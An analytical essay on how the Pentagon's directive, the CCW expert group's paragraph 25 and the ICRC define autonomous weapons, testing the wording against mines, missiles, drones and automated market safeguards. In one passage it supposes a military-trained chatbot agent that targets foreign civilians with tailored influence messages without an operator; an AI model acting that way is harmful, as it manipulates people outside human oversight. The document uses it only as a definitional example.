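Under a clause on homing munitions, weapons that lock on to a target after launch count as semi-autonomous if their users rely on tactics "to maximize the probability" that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only targets an operator selected. A brigade could argue that it met this condition by choosing an empty area. But the clause doesn't specify how high the probability or how recent the information about the area must be.

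By contrast, operators in Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, selected the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security, and the drones could continue after losing the radio signal. Parked aircraft are still a discrete group a few minutes later. The weapon's software could be identical in the two cases, and the classification would differ only because the targets behave differently.

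The classification also matters after the attack. Just Security warns that if the swarm broke the laws of war, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original strike was responsible. A designer could avoid much of this difficulty by making the drones break off or ask an operator when they lose the group. That would also fit the directive's rule for weapons that can't finish an engagement as their commander intended.

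### Capability or permitted use

For newer drones, it matters in practice whether "can select" refers to what a weapon is able to do or to what its owner allows. The American company Anduril makes two drones, the Altius 600 and 700, that can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a team. Just Security reports that Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", which would make them operator-supervised autonomous weapons. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said an operator must make the final decision on each target, and drones used that way are semi-autonomous.

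STM, the Turkish manufacturer of the Kargu-2 drone, says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. Some analysts inferred that the drone had been choosing its own targets in Libya, because a 2021 United Nations report on the war there described its use against supply convoys and retreating fighters with no data link to an operator. The missing data link is weak evidence, since a drone could lose contact after its operator has picked a target. If the analysts were nevertheless right about the software, the Kargu-2 would count as autonomous based on its capability but semi-autonomous based on its permitted use.

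On the default reading of "can", the Pentagon's definition covers the Altius if the requirement for operator approval is a setting, but not if Anduril would have to rewrite the software to remove it. The available accounts do not make clear which is true. This reading also covers the Kargu-2 if it has a mode for picking targets on its own, regardless of what STM recommends.

Just Security concludes that a weapon is autonomous partly because someone chooses to let it act alone. That is a fair description of how armed forces operate, but it fits the directive's review rules better than its definition. A semi-autonomous weapon needs no senior review unless it has a mode "intended to function" as an autonomous weapon. A company could therefore build a drone that can attack on its own, deliver it with the intention that it attack only with an operator's approval, and have a good case that it needs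 no review.

The directive has two safeguards against this. Acquisition guidance must require officials to document why a weapon falls within an exemption, and commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that goes outside the exemptions. Outsiders can hardly tell whether the safeguards work. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has revealed little about which weapons have been through the process.

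Lundgren and Wood raise a different problem with "can". A broken weapon cannot, strictly speaking, select and engage anything, so a fault would take it outside the definition just when a rule might be most useful. They would instead judge a weapon by what its designers built it to do. The objection hardly matters for senior review, because officials assess a design before anyone fields it. It would matter more in a law that applied to each use of a weapon.

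### The chatbot objection and the defence of functional definitions

Lundgren and Wood also think the definition is too broad. They imagine a chatbot that a military has trained for information operations and equipped to act as an agent. It picks out foreign civilians online and sends them individually tailored messages, with no operator involved. Because it selects targets and, in one sense of the word, engages them, the definition would put it in the same category as a drone armed with missiles. They add that the definition could also cover assault dogs, and even soldiers if an army counts as a system made up of smaller systems.

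The objection works much better against the definition alone than against the whole directive. The directive governs the application of force, including non-lethal and non-kinetic force, and excludes cyberspace capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system. A persuasive message is hard to describe as force. As with mines, the other provisions exclude the chatbot, although the definition alone would arguably cover it. Anyone who copied the definition into another law without those provisions would do well to add that engaging a target means using force against it.

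The United States defends the broad wording. In its view, the legally important feature is that people can rely on the machine to select and engage targets, however simple or sophisticated its reasoning. It compares the choice of algorithm to the choice of rocket fuel. The law of war governs how people use a rocket, regardless of whether it burns solid or liquid propellant. A definition based on technical criteria or "levels" of autonomy could also go out of date as the technology changed.

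The older systems support this argument well. The directive's definition, largely unchanged since 2012, covers both the Harpy and the V2U. A definition that required machine learning would cover the V2U but not the Harpy, even though nobody checks the individual target of either weapon. The directive addresses the added risks of AI by requiring extra testing of weapons that contain it, and those requirements seem a better place for technical detail than the definition.

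However, a definition based on function still needs thresholds. In the case of the scattered tanks, knowing more about the drones' algorithms would not settle what the operator had selected, because the question is entirely about function.

An operator may also approve a machine's recommendations without much thought. The United States accepts that someone who reflexively presses a button to approve them exercises little, if any, judgment. But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon sets no minimum level of judgment, so pressing the button would be enough to meet it. The directive relies on a separate duty to design both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States says "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. That may be sensible policy, but it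 leaves another threshold unclear.

### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to issue an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The memorandum is generally meant to speed up military use of AI while keeping the systems controllable and respecting the chain of command. It does not define an autonomous weapon or specify whether the existing definitions should change.

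A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would protect service members and allies if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

Others proposed changes to the wording. Just Security wanted the Pentagon to clarify how tightly bounded a target group must be, and to consider AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action to commanders. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, went further and argued for treating the software that runs the chain from detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. Under the present text, if software in a headquarters draws up a list of targets and an officer approves it, each missile fired at a listed target is semi-autonomous,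 but it is doubtful whether the software is a weapon system.

No revised directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. A paper by Lundgren and Wood, dated 3 November, still gives the 2023 wording as the Pentagon's definition. Meanwhile, the department is reorganising its drone forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the department plans to have a new command for autonomous weapons working by October 2027, but mentioned no new directive. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it, but the 2023 text is the latest version that outsiders can test.

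## The text agreed in Geneva tested

The Pentagon could write its definition alone, but the CCW's expert group works by consensus, so any state could block a sentence it disliked. The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later told a preparatory meeting that no delegation had got its preferred outcome, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

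### The words of paragraph 25

Paragraph 25 of the report, as quoted by EJIL:Talk!, gives a lethal autonomous weapon system four features:

- It is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together".
- It is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target".
- It can do this "in a way that results in loss of life".
- It can do this "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

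Three sub-paragraphs, which took shape in drafts from December 2025 onwards, qualify the main sentence. Under sub-paragraph (a), a weapon still meets the description if people chose the set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. Under sub-paragraph (b), a weapon is not excluded merely because someone can use it without killing anyone. Sub-paragraph (c) leaves the description open to change. In December 2025 it mentioned the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", but the paragraph has no list of exclusions like the Pentagon's.

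A few hours before the report's adoption, the chair stated for the record how the group understood these words. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that "capable of" applies to everything after it, including the manner of engagement. Neither a weapon's primary function nor its designers' intended purpose matters. The group had considered proposals based on those criteria and had not adopted them.

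The group's mandate concerns "emerging technologies", which suggests that its purpose is to control new technology. But most of the rules it drafted aim at compliance with the law of armed conflict, and GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December, says that law applies "regardless of the technology used". The test therefore compares the verdicts with the intended answers for each purpose.

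### Which weapons each draft let in

The group's running draft was initially close to the Pentagon's definition. The July 2024 version, reproduced in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) by the campaign group Article 36, covered weapon systems that could "select and engage a target" after activation without further help from a human operator. It would have covered the Harpy and, without an exclusion for mines, the influence mine.

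In Sari's account of the later versions, the August 2024 draft added identification as a separate function and extended to systems that merely "support the accomplishment of these tasks". That would have covered software such as the Pentagon's Project Maven, which picks out objects in video and satellite images for human analysts but does not fire weapons. The clause on support was removed by November.

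The November 2024 draft covered systems able "to identify and/or select, and engage a target". With "or", a weapon could qualify by identifying a target and attacking it, even if people had made every choice. HARM does roughly this when it detects the emissions of the radar its crew has picked, so the draft arguably covered it. Some delegations wanted to keep "and/or" to prevent loopholes. Others wanted "and", to avoid regulating weapons that armed forces already use lawfully. They cited the group's 2019 conclusions as a precedent, although Sari points out that the 2019 text has "or".

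In May 2025, the chair shortened the phrase to "select and engage", on the understanding that selecting includes identifying. Several states objected that this blurred the boundary between weapons covered by the talks and those outside them. A September draft restored "identify" and defined it as scanning the environment for potential targets and matching a person or object against a target profile. That draft still covered a weapon even if an operator had set "the target(s)", which, read literally, would have included HARM.

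The December draft dropped the definition of identifying and referred only to an operator who sets "the parameters of the target(s)". This wording clearly covered the Harpy, but some delegations still feared it would cover their homing missiles too. In March 2026, the chair added a sentence excluding systems when people had chosen the specific targets. By June, the exclusion also applied when people had chosen a "group of targets".

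Other changes came in the last week. UNODA (2026), the UN disarmament office's page for the session, lists new suggestions from the chair on paragraph 25 dated 31 August and a revised draft report dated 3 September. The phrase on loss of life was added to the main sentence during those days.

| Draft | Main change | Effect on the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | "Select and engage" | Harpy and influence mine in; HARM out |
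| August 2024 | Adds identifying, and systems that "support" the tasks | Software that only recommends targets in |
| November 2024 | "Identify and/or select, and engage" | Such software out; HARM arguably in |
| May 2025 | "Select and engage", with selecting read broadly | Boundary with HARM disputed |
| September 2025 | "Identify, select and engage", even if an operator set the target | HARM in, read literally |
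| December 2025 | Refers to target parameters instead | Harpy clearly in; HARM unclear |
| June 2026 | Leaves out systems whose specific target or group people determine | HARM out |
| September 2026 | "Capable of", "operating together" and loss of life | Harpy in; HARM out; edges of a networked system less clear |

The December draft required that no human operator intervene "in the execution of these tasks". The quoted words were gone by June, a deletion that attracted less attention, so the final text doesn't specify when intervention counts. As in the thermostat example, the verdicts below assume that only intervention after activation matters, which is surely what the drafters meant.

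### Selection as shared work

Sari doubts that any weapon selects its targets entirely by itself. In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, the alliance's governing council first approves the kinds of target planners may consider. Staff then locate and describe candidates, check the intelligence, review whether an attack would be lawful and rank what remains. A commander approves the final list. Before firing, the unit must confirm that the object in front of it is the one on the list. Selection is this whole process of narrowing, and identification happens at several points in it.

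An autonomous weapon usually performs only the last part of targeting, as the Harpy does when it finds a radar of a kind its crew has chosen. Sari thinks a weapon that did everything from finding new kinds of target to reviewing their legality is unrealistic for now, because it would have to carry nearly as much computing power and intelligence as a headquarters has.

If "selecting" in paragraph 25 meant the whole process, the text would cover no existing weapon, because none can do all of it without people. The first part of sub-paragraph (a) rules out that reading. Under it, a weapon still fits the description even when people have chosen the category of target.

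"Identifying" is less certain. Sari finds five meanings in the group's debates:

- detecting that something is there
- confirming that an object is the target already chosen
- matching an object against a stored profile
- building that profile before the weapon is activated
- classifying an object as a lawful target

The meaning given to "identify" can decide whether a system meets the definition. If detection is enough, a contact mine identifies a ship. If identifying requires a legal judgment, even the Harpy fails, because it cannot determine whether an attack on a radar beside a school would be lawful. The test here treats identification as profile matching, which Sari calls the dominant meaning and which sub-paragraph (a) appears to use.

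Sari would return to "select and engage", read "select" broadly, and focus on which tasks people perform before activation and which they leave to the weapon. Opponents of the three-verb version worry that a weapon could escape the definition if a person performed just one of the functions, perhaps by approving the machine's proposals without thought. Sari accepts the worry but rejects "or" as the remedy, because people who do all the identifying or all the selecting have in effect already chosen the target.

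That approach separates the Harpy from HARM well, but it still needs a threshold, because people can narrow a weapon's options gradually. A crew might let a Harpy attack any radar of a certain type within 100 kilometres, or only within 500 metres of a position where scouts saw one that morning. At some point the weapon is only finding what its crew chose, and describing what the crew and the weapon each do doesn't establish where that point is.

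### Do mines only react?

Sari classifies mines as weapons that select nothing. On this view, a mine or booby-trap typically applies "no discriminating criteria", makes "no comparative choice" and merely reacts to its surroundings.

A contact mine has no profile to match and nothing to choose between, so it neither identifies nor selects a target, and paragraph 25 doesn't cover it.

Sari describes selection in general as requiring alternative candidates, criteria for telling them apart, and a decision that prefers some and sets others aside. An influence mine meets all three requirements in a crude form. Passing ships are the candidates, the minefield planner supplies the criteria, and the mine attacks one ship but ignores another that falls short of its settings.

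A defender of the "mines react" view could reply that the mine never compares two ships side by side. But the Harpy may also encounter one radar at a time, and Sari counts its match between a signal and its library as genuine selection. The Harpy does search for a target while the mine waits, but paragraph 25 does not require a system to search or move. The September 2025 definition of identifying referred to scanning, and the group left it out of the later drafts.

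CAPTOR is even harder to describe as merely reacting, since it ignored surface ships and launched a torpedo at submarines. If "selecting" means the same thing for every machine, an interpretation that covers the Harpy also covers CAPTOR and the influence mine.

Sari's word "typically" allows for such exceptions, and Sari quotes a definition of a mine from Amended Protocol II, which does not apply to anti-ship mines at sea. As worded, paragraph 25 therefore covers two naval weapons that many delegations probably thought they had left to another treaty. Negotiators who want to leave them out would have to add an exclusion.

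There is no sharp boundary between contact mines and influence mines. A contact mine with a copper antenna responds to steel hulls through chemistry alone, without a stored profile. A designer could get the same behaviour from a magnetic sensor and a threshold, but that mine would be matching a signal against a setting. Two mines that sink the same ships could therefore be classified differently because of how their triggers work.

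### When people have chosen the target

HARM falls outside paragraph 25 in the mode tested here, because its crew has determined the specific radar. The United States had argued for this result in a September 2025 paper, CCW/GGE.1/2025/WP.6, which Sari cites. It considered it sensible to exclude weapons that only strike a target their operator has already chosen. The paper's examples included missiles that lock on after launch, which an operator generally fires expecting them to find the intended target.

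The American reasoning works for HARM, whose short flight leaves little opportunity to find another target, but it is weaker for a missile that can search. The old Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile searched for a ship that the launching crew had detected earlier. After half an hour, a ship moving at 50 kilometres an hour could be 25 kilometres away, so the missile could find a different ship even if the crew honestly expected to hit the original one.

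On 31 August 2026, states argued about how to word the exclusion, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The chair had suggested "specific group of targets", but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and several delegations preferred "group of specific targets". Bangladesh explained that the chair's version might let a weapon find individual targets within a broader category, whereas the alternative would require a person to determine each one. South Korea and Spain thought a second "specific" added nothing.

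Ireland objected on different grounds, arguing that an exclusion with no limits of time or place creates a loophole, because an operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the moment and circumstances of the attack, and Ireland, New Zealand and others supported the idea.

The chair's version prevailed. In the understanding he recorded before adoption, a specific group is one that the people behind the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. A category within which the weapon determines what to attack does not qualify. The Harpy's targets are therefore not a specific group, because "radars of this type" is a category. The same is true of the V2U's targets in its reported mode.

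The Geneva text does not settle the case of the scattered tanks, which was also a problem for the Pentagon's very similar phrase. The brigade determined a particular formation, but the chair did not address how long that determination lasts. The wording "group of specific targets" would have given a clearer answer, because once the drones lost track of individual tanks, those tanks would no longer have counted as chosen by a person.

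Ship defences raise a related difficulty. Suppose an Aegis crew sees eight cruise missiles approaching, treats them as one raid and switches to full automatic mode. The crew could argue that it has determined a specific group, which would take Aegis outside the description just as it starts firing by itself. The argument is weak if the system will also fire at a ninth object that meets its criteria, but stronger if the software limits it to the eight tracks the crew has marked.

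The parts of paragraph 25 conflict when applied to Aegis set to require approval for each launch. The main sentence is about capability, and Aegis can attack without approval after a change of settings. Sub-paragraph (a) excludes a system "when" people determine the specific target, which seems to refer to actual use. There is a good argument for giving the exclusion priority. The main sentence already leaves out a weapon that can attack only what people have chosen, because that weapon does not select anything, so the exclusion would add little unless it also applied to weapons with several modes. But the chair insisted that the whole description concerns capability, and a tester cannot resolve the conflict from the text.

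### Loss of life

Phalanx normally shoots at missiles, which have nobody aboard. If paragraph 25 covered only engagements that killed someone, Phalanx would almost always fall outside it.

The word "capable" changes the result because Phalanx can also shoot down a crewed aircraft, as it did in 1996. It is therefore capable of engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life, whatever it usually fires at.

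Lundgren and Wood go further, arguing that the phrase makes the definition far too broad because even a system designed to attack only objects can kill when debris from its target falls on an inhabited area. An interceptor that destroys a drone above a city could do this. If that possibility is enough, it's hard to think of a weapon that the phrase excludes. Even a device that caught small drones in a net could drop one on a pedestrian.

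They are right that the phrase excludes little. Deleting it would not change the result for any test case, because each of the weapons can kill. Whether this breadth is a fault depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule is against unlawful attacks, falling debris is a reason to include an interceptor, because an attacker has to weigh expected harm to civilians. The phrase would be too broad for a rule confined to machines built to kill people.

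The obvious alternative is to ask what a weapon was designed to do. Phalanx would then probably fall outside the definition. The manufacturer of a Harpy could say that it was designed to destroy radars, not their crews, and mines are designed to sink ships. A test of design purpose could therefore exclude most of the older weapons without making them any less deadly. Ireland opposed introducing "design" for this reason, calling it another loophole.

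The phrase makes more sense as a compromise than as a way to exclude systems from the definition. The group's mandate concerned "lethal" systems, and some states wanted lethality in the main sentence. Panama replied that "lethal" has no legal basis in the law of armed conflict, which also protects civilians from injury and their property from damage. New Zealand was wary of adding lethality but suggested that, if states did so, they should make clear that it refers to what a weapon can do. The chair's explanation of "capable" makes this clear.

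### Components operating together

Earlier drafts required the parts of a system to be "functionally integrated". Sari explains on EJIL:Talk! that this would exclude a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without the data. The new wording, "operating together", could describe a much looser connection. The chair believed that both phrases meant the same thing, but Sari questions this.

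The change alters none of the nine verdicts. CAPTOR's sonar and torpedo operate together under either wording, as do Phalanx's radar and gun. The change matters in networks, where one sensor may spot a target, a computer elsewhere may check it, and the closest weapon may attack. The combination can differ from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to know in advance which equipment belongs to the weapon system. Sari warns that sensors which are not weapons might then need the legal review that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons.

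The new wording also matters for the targeting software that the Pentagon's directive handles poorly. A program that only recommends targets is not a weapon. But if it sends its recommendations to a missile launcher, and someone can switch off the setting that requires an officer's approval, the program and launcher together may be capable of all three functions.

### The verdicts under both purposes

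| Test case and mode | Verdict | Result if the purpose is preventing unlawful attacks | Result if the purpose is controlling new technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact mine, moored and armed | Not covered | Under-inclusion | Match |
| Influence mine, with a ship counter | Covered | Match | Over-inclusion |
| CAPTOR, activated | Covered | Match | Over-inclusion |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Covered | Match | Over-inclusion |
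| Aegis, approval for each launch | Cannot be settled | Capability or use unclear | Capability or use unclear |
| Aegis, full automatic mode | Covered | Match | Over-inclusion |
| Harpy, after launch | Covered | Match | Over-inclusion |
| HARM, fired at a chosen radar | Not covered | Match | Match |
| V2U, reported mode | Covered | Match | Match |

Paragraph 25 does well when judged as a rule against unlawful attacks. It produces seven matches, compared with five for the Pentagon's definition with its exclusions. The influence mine and CAPTOR account for the difference. Paragraph 25 fails to cover one weapon that it should, the contact mine, which Hague Convention VIII already regulates by name.

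If the Geneva text is judged as a rule on new technology, it covers five systems that it should not. A government that joined the talks to discuss artificial intelligence could fairly complain that the text describes a seabed mine. The text does not refer to learning, software or unpredictability, an omission that Nigeria praised as technological neutrality.

### The ICRC's broader definition

The ICRC has used its own definition since the talks began. According to Sari, it started in 2014 with four functions: acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. In 2015 it broadened selection to include the earlier steps, so selecting a target meant to "search for or detect, identify, track" it. Attacking included intercepting, neutralising and damaging. The ICRC's latest definition describes weapons that "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention".

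This is broader than paragraph 25 because it has no condition about loss of life. Phalanx qualifies without any argument about aircraft or debris, since intercepting a missile is enough under the 2015 explanation. CAPTOR, the Harpy, the V2U and Aegis in full automatic mode also qualify. HARM does not if its crew has chosen the radar. The latest version may be narrower in one respect. It refers to weapons that "select and engage", without "can" or "capable of", so it excludes Aegis when each launch requires approval, as intended.

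Whether mines meet the definition depends on how one reads the 2015 list of verbs. An influence mine detects a ship and matches its signal but does not track it, so it does not qualify if a weapon must perform every function on the list. If any one function is enough, even a contact mine may qualify, because it detects a hull by touch. Lundgren and Wood adopt something like the wider reading. They attribute the standard definition to the ICRC, the Pentagon and others, and conclude that it covers missile interceptors, anti-radiation missiles and even landmines.

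A later proposal suggests that the ICRC also reads the concept widely. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to ban lethal autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. Amended Protocol II uses the same three nouns to define a mine. The proposal would make little sense if a weapon that merely responds to contact could never be autonomous.

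The ICRC nevertheless supported the draft of paragraph 25 as "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it. Its main complaints concerned the rules that follow the definition. Besides the ban on weapons triggered by people, it wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may no longer be carrying them when a weapon strikes it, while a warship is still military. Phalanx firing at missiles and the Harpy attacking air defence radars could satisfy that restriction, but an influence mine that sinks the third ship to pass might not, because that ship could be civilian.

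### The decision of November 2026

Paragraph 25 does not bind any state. Before the report was adopted, Turkey stated for the record that it regarded the paragraph as descriptive and that the agreed elements created no new legal obligations. The expert group recommended that the CCW's next review conference endorse the elements, without prejudging what kind of instrument might follow.

That conference, the seventh, ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST, a legal news service, reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate under the consensus rule. Stop Killer Robots, however, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already governs these weapons.

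The 128 parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will decide after the drafting is finished whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

The wording may therefore change again, and could depend on whether the text is voluntary or binding. A state that accepts a broad description in a voluntary framework may want Phalanx or its naval mines excluded if the same description imposes binding duties. The December 2025 draft, for example, recommended that states make sure they can deactivate these weapons in time or build in a self-disabling mechanism. An influence mine would need a timer or a remote link to meet that condition.

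## Automated trading as a test case

Stock markets use two kinds of automatic system that people often confuse. A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move by an amount the exchanges announced in advance, but it doesn't buy or sell anything. A trading algorithm sends orders to buy or sell and chooses at least some of their details, such as the time, price or size. Neither has to wait for a person, so a definition based only on the absence of a human would treat them alike. The EU's definition of algorithmic trading separates them, but it also includes the phrase "limited or no human intervention", which closely resembles phrases in the weapon definitions.

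### The market-wide circuit breaker

American exchanges adopted their first market-wide circuit breaker in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 percent in one day. The current version halts trading in all US shares and share options when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7, 13 or 20 percent below the previous day's close. A fall of 7 or 13 percent before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and each of these halts can happen only once a day. A fall of 20 percent at any time ends trading for the day.

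If the index closed at 6,000 yesterday, today's triggers are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. If the index reaches 5,580 at 11:00 a.m., trading stops until 11:15. A further fall to 5,400 does not stop trading again, because the first halt has already happened and the index is still above the second trigger. If the index first reaches 5,580 at 3:30 p.m., trading continues.

The exchanges, with advisers from large trading firms, later reviewed how the breaker had worked in March 2020. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes the steps. Before the market opens, a system that consolidates market data calculates the three triggers. From 9:30 a.m., the system receives a new index value every second and compares it with the triggers. When the index crosses a trigger, the system sends a message, and each exchange then sends a halt message for every share it lists.

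CME, the Chicago exchange where futures on the same index trade, did not subscribe to the data feed that carried these messages. Its staff heard on a conference call with the stock exchanges that the breaker had tripped, and they halted futures trading by hand, about a minute late. About 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. The breaker therefore provides two test cases, because a law limited to systems that act without human intervention would cover the halt in shares but not the halt in futures.

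The breaker's history also shows that an exact threshold can go out of date. The breaker originally tripped when the Dow fell by a set number of points. The first trigger, 250 points, was a 12 percent fall in 1988. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised it to 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that this was a fall of only 4.5 percent. The breaker tripped twice on one day that month, and the second halt closed the market early. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, concluded that the triggers were much too low, and the exchanges switched to percentages. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow fell about 9 percent and rebounded within minutes without reaching the new 10 percent trigger, so the exchanges lowered it. A definition that contains a number may need similar revisions.

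### Price bands for single stocks

A second safeguard applies to individual shares. According to the website of the LULD ("limit up-limit down") Plan, software calculates a reference price for each share, normally its average trading price over the previous five minutes. It then sets a band around that price, and nobody may trade outside it. For shares in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, a broader index, the limits are 5 percent either way if the share closed above $3 the day before. Most other shares above $3 have limits of 10 percent, and cheaper ones have wider limits. In the last 25 minutes of the day, the limits double for shares in the two indexes and for other shares below $3.

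If a large company's share has a reference price of $25, its lower limit is $23.75 and its upper limit is $26.25. The share enters a "limit state" if the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell drops to $23.75 and the highest price any buyer will pay is below that. Trading carries on normally if buyers accept all those offers, or the sellers withdraw them, within 15 seconds. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it for at least five minutes.

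The reference price changes only when the latest five-minute average differs from it by at least 1 percent. If the average falls to $24.60, the lower limit moves to $23.37 (24.60 × 0.95). A share that falls slowly can therefore lose a lot of value over a morning without triggering a pause. The software resets the limits using recent prices, but its formula stays the same, so it does not learn in the sense used for the weapons.

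The plan also lets the listing exchange decide whether to pause trading when buyers' bids have dropped below the lower limit but sellers are still asking for more than that limit.

### The halts of March 2020

The market-wide circuit breaker tripped on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. The index had fallen 7 percent each time, and on 16 March it reached that threshold one second after the market opened. Trading in more than 9,000 securities stopped promptly. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that reached the public data feed after the halts began.

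The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, mainly because quoted prices became steadier after trading resumed. The group represented the exchanges that run the breaker, so outside evidence is useful. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, which analyses the same four halts, is a little less favourable. It reports that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after reopening, but so did trading volume, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most. It concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market.

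Some critics fear that a circuit breaker can speed up a fall because traders rush to sell before it trips. In 2016, members of an SEC advisory committee cited signs of this in China and suggested raising the first American trigger to 10 percent. The working group found no such effect in March 2020. It noted that the index kept falling after each halt, but that is weak evidence about why people sold beforehand. Its better evidence is that the index fell 6 percent on 11 March without reaching the trigger, though a few days in one month are not enough to settle the question.

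### 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell 7.8 percent, but the market-wide circuit breaker did not trip because it follows the official index, which fell only 5.2 percent. SEC staff explained the difference in a research note whose summary appears in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The index used prices from the exchange where each company was listed, and many companies had not yet opened for trading on the New York Stock Exchange. The index still contained Friday's closing prices for those companies, so the breaker applied its rule correctly to data that was partly out of date.

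The single-stock bands, meanwhile, triggered 1,278 pauses, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 affected just 327 exchange-traded products (mostly funds that people buy and sell like shares), an average of more than three each. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, traced the price swings behind these pauses to a surge in trading and a shortage of standing orders to absorb it.

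Another safeguard limited how far a price could move in the auction that restarted trading on NYSE Arca, an exchange that lists many of these funds. According to The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*, these limits slowed the funds' recovery and left many orders unfilled.

The exchanges responded by changing how trading restarts. Under the old rule, other exchanges could resume trading after ten minutes even if the listing exchange had not reopened. The SEC approved a rule that keeps trading paused until the listing exchange reopens, unless a technical fault prevents it from doing so (*Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment*, Federal Register, 2017). Trading also cannot restart without price bands.

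Even on ordinary days, many pauses may do little good. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, found that in the plan's early years prices tended to return to their earlier bands after a pause. This suggests that a brief shortage of orders caused many of the price moves. They also found that cancelled trades, their measure of obvious errors, did not fall overall from their level under the simpler rule the plan replaced.

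### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its order router, SMARS, cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened.

SMARS took a customer's order and, depending on how many shares were available, sent one or more smaller orders to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders with that setting started the old function when they reached the eighth server.

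Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight had moved the counting step to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. The server therefore kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' orders. From 212 customer orders, it made 4 million trades, an average of almost 19,000 per order. It traded 397 million shares in 154 companies. For 37 of those companies, the share price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

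Knight's staff could have intervened. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned an error in SMARS, but the system was not designed as an alarm and nobody acted on the emails. After the opening, senior staff saw large holdings building up in one account but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but it was not linked to any system that could stop orders. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

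None of this required artificial intelligence. Power Peg did not learn or predict anything, so a definition that requires either ability would exclude it.

### Intended answers for trading systems

The intended answers need a stated purpose. *RTS 6* (2015), a draft of the EU's technical standard for algorithmic trading, gives as its guiding principle the effect that algorithms may have on the "fair and orderly functioning of the market". On that basis, there is reason to cover a system if a fault or a bad choice in it could send disruptive orders to the market. The intended answers are as follows:

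- The market-wide breaker, in its automatic mode for shares, should not be covered. It sends no orders, and the SEC already approves the rules under which exchanges run it.
- A stop-loss order, which sells a fixed number of shares if the price falls to a level the investor has set, should not be covered. It can produce only one sale, and the investor has chosen its size and trigger.
- An execution algorithm, which a trader tells to buy 100,000 shares during the day and which chooses when to buy and how many at a time, should be covered. A fault could make it buy far too many or far too fast.
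- A pure order router, which chooses an exchange and passes each order on unchanged, should be covered. It makes no other choice, but a fault like Knight's could make it send the same order thousands of times.
- A trading agent built on a language model, which has access to an account and chooses what to buy and sell, should be covered whether or not its user approves each order. A user may approve an order without examining it, and many copies of one model could react to the same news in the same way. This agent is the modern control case.

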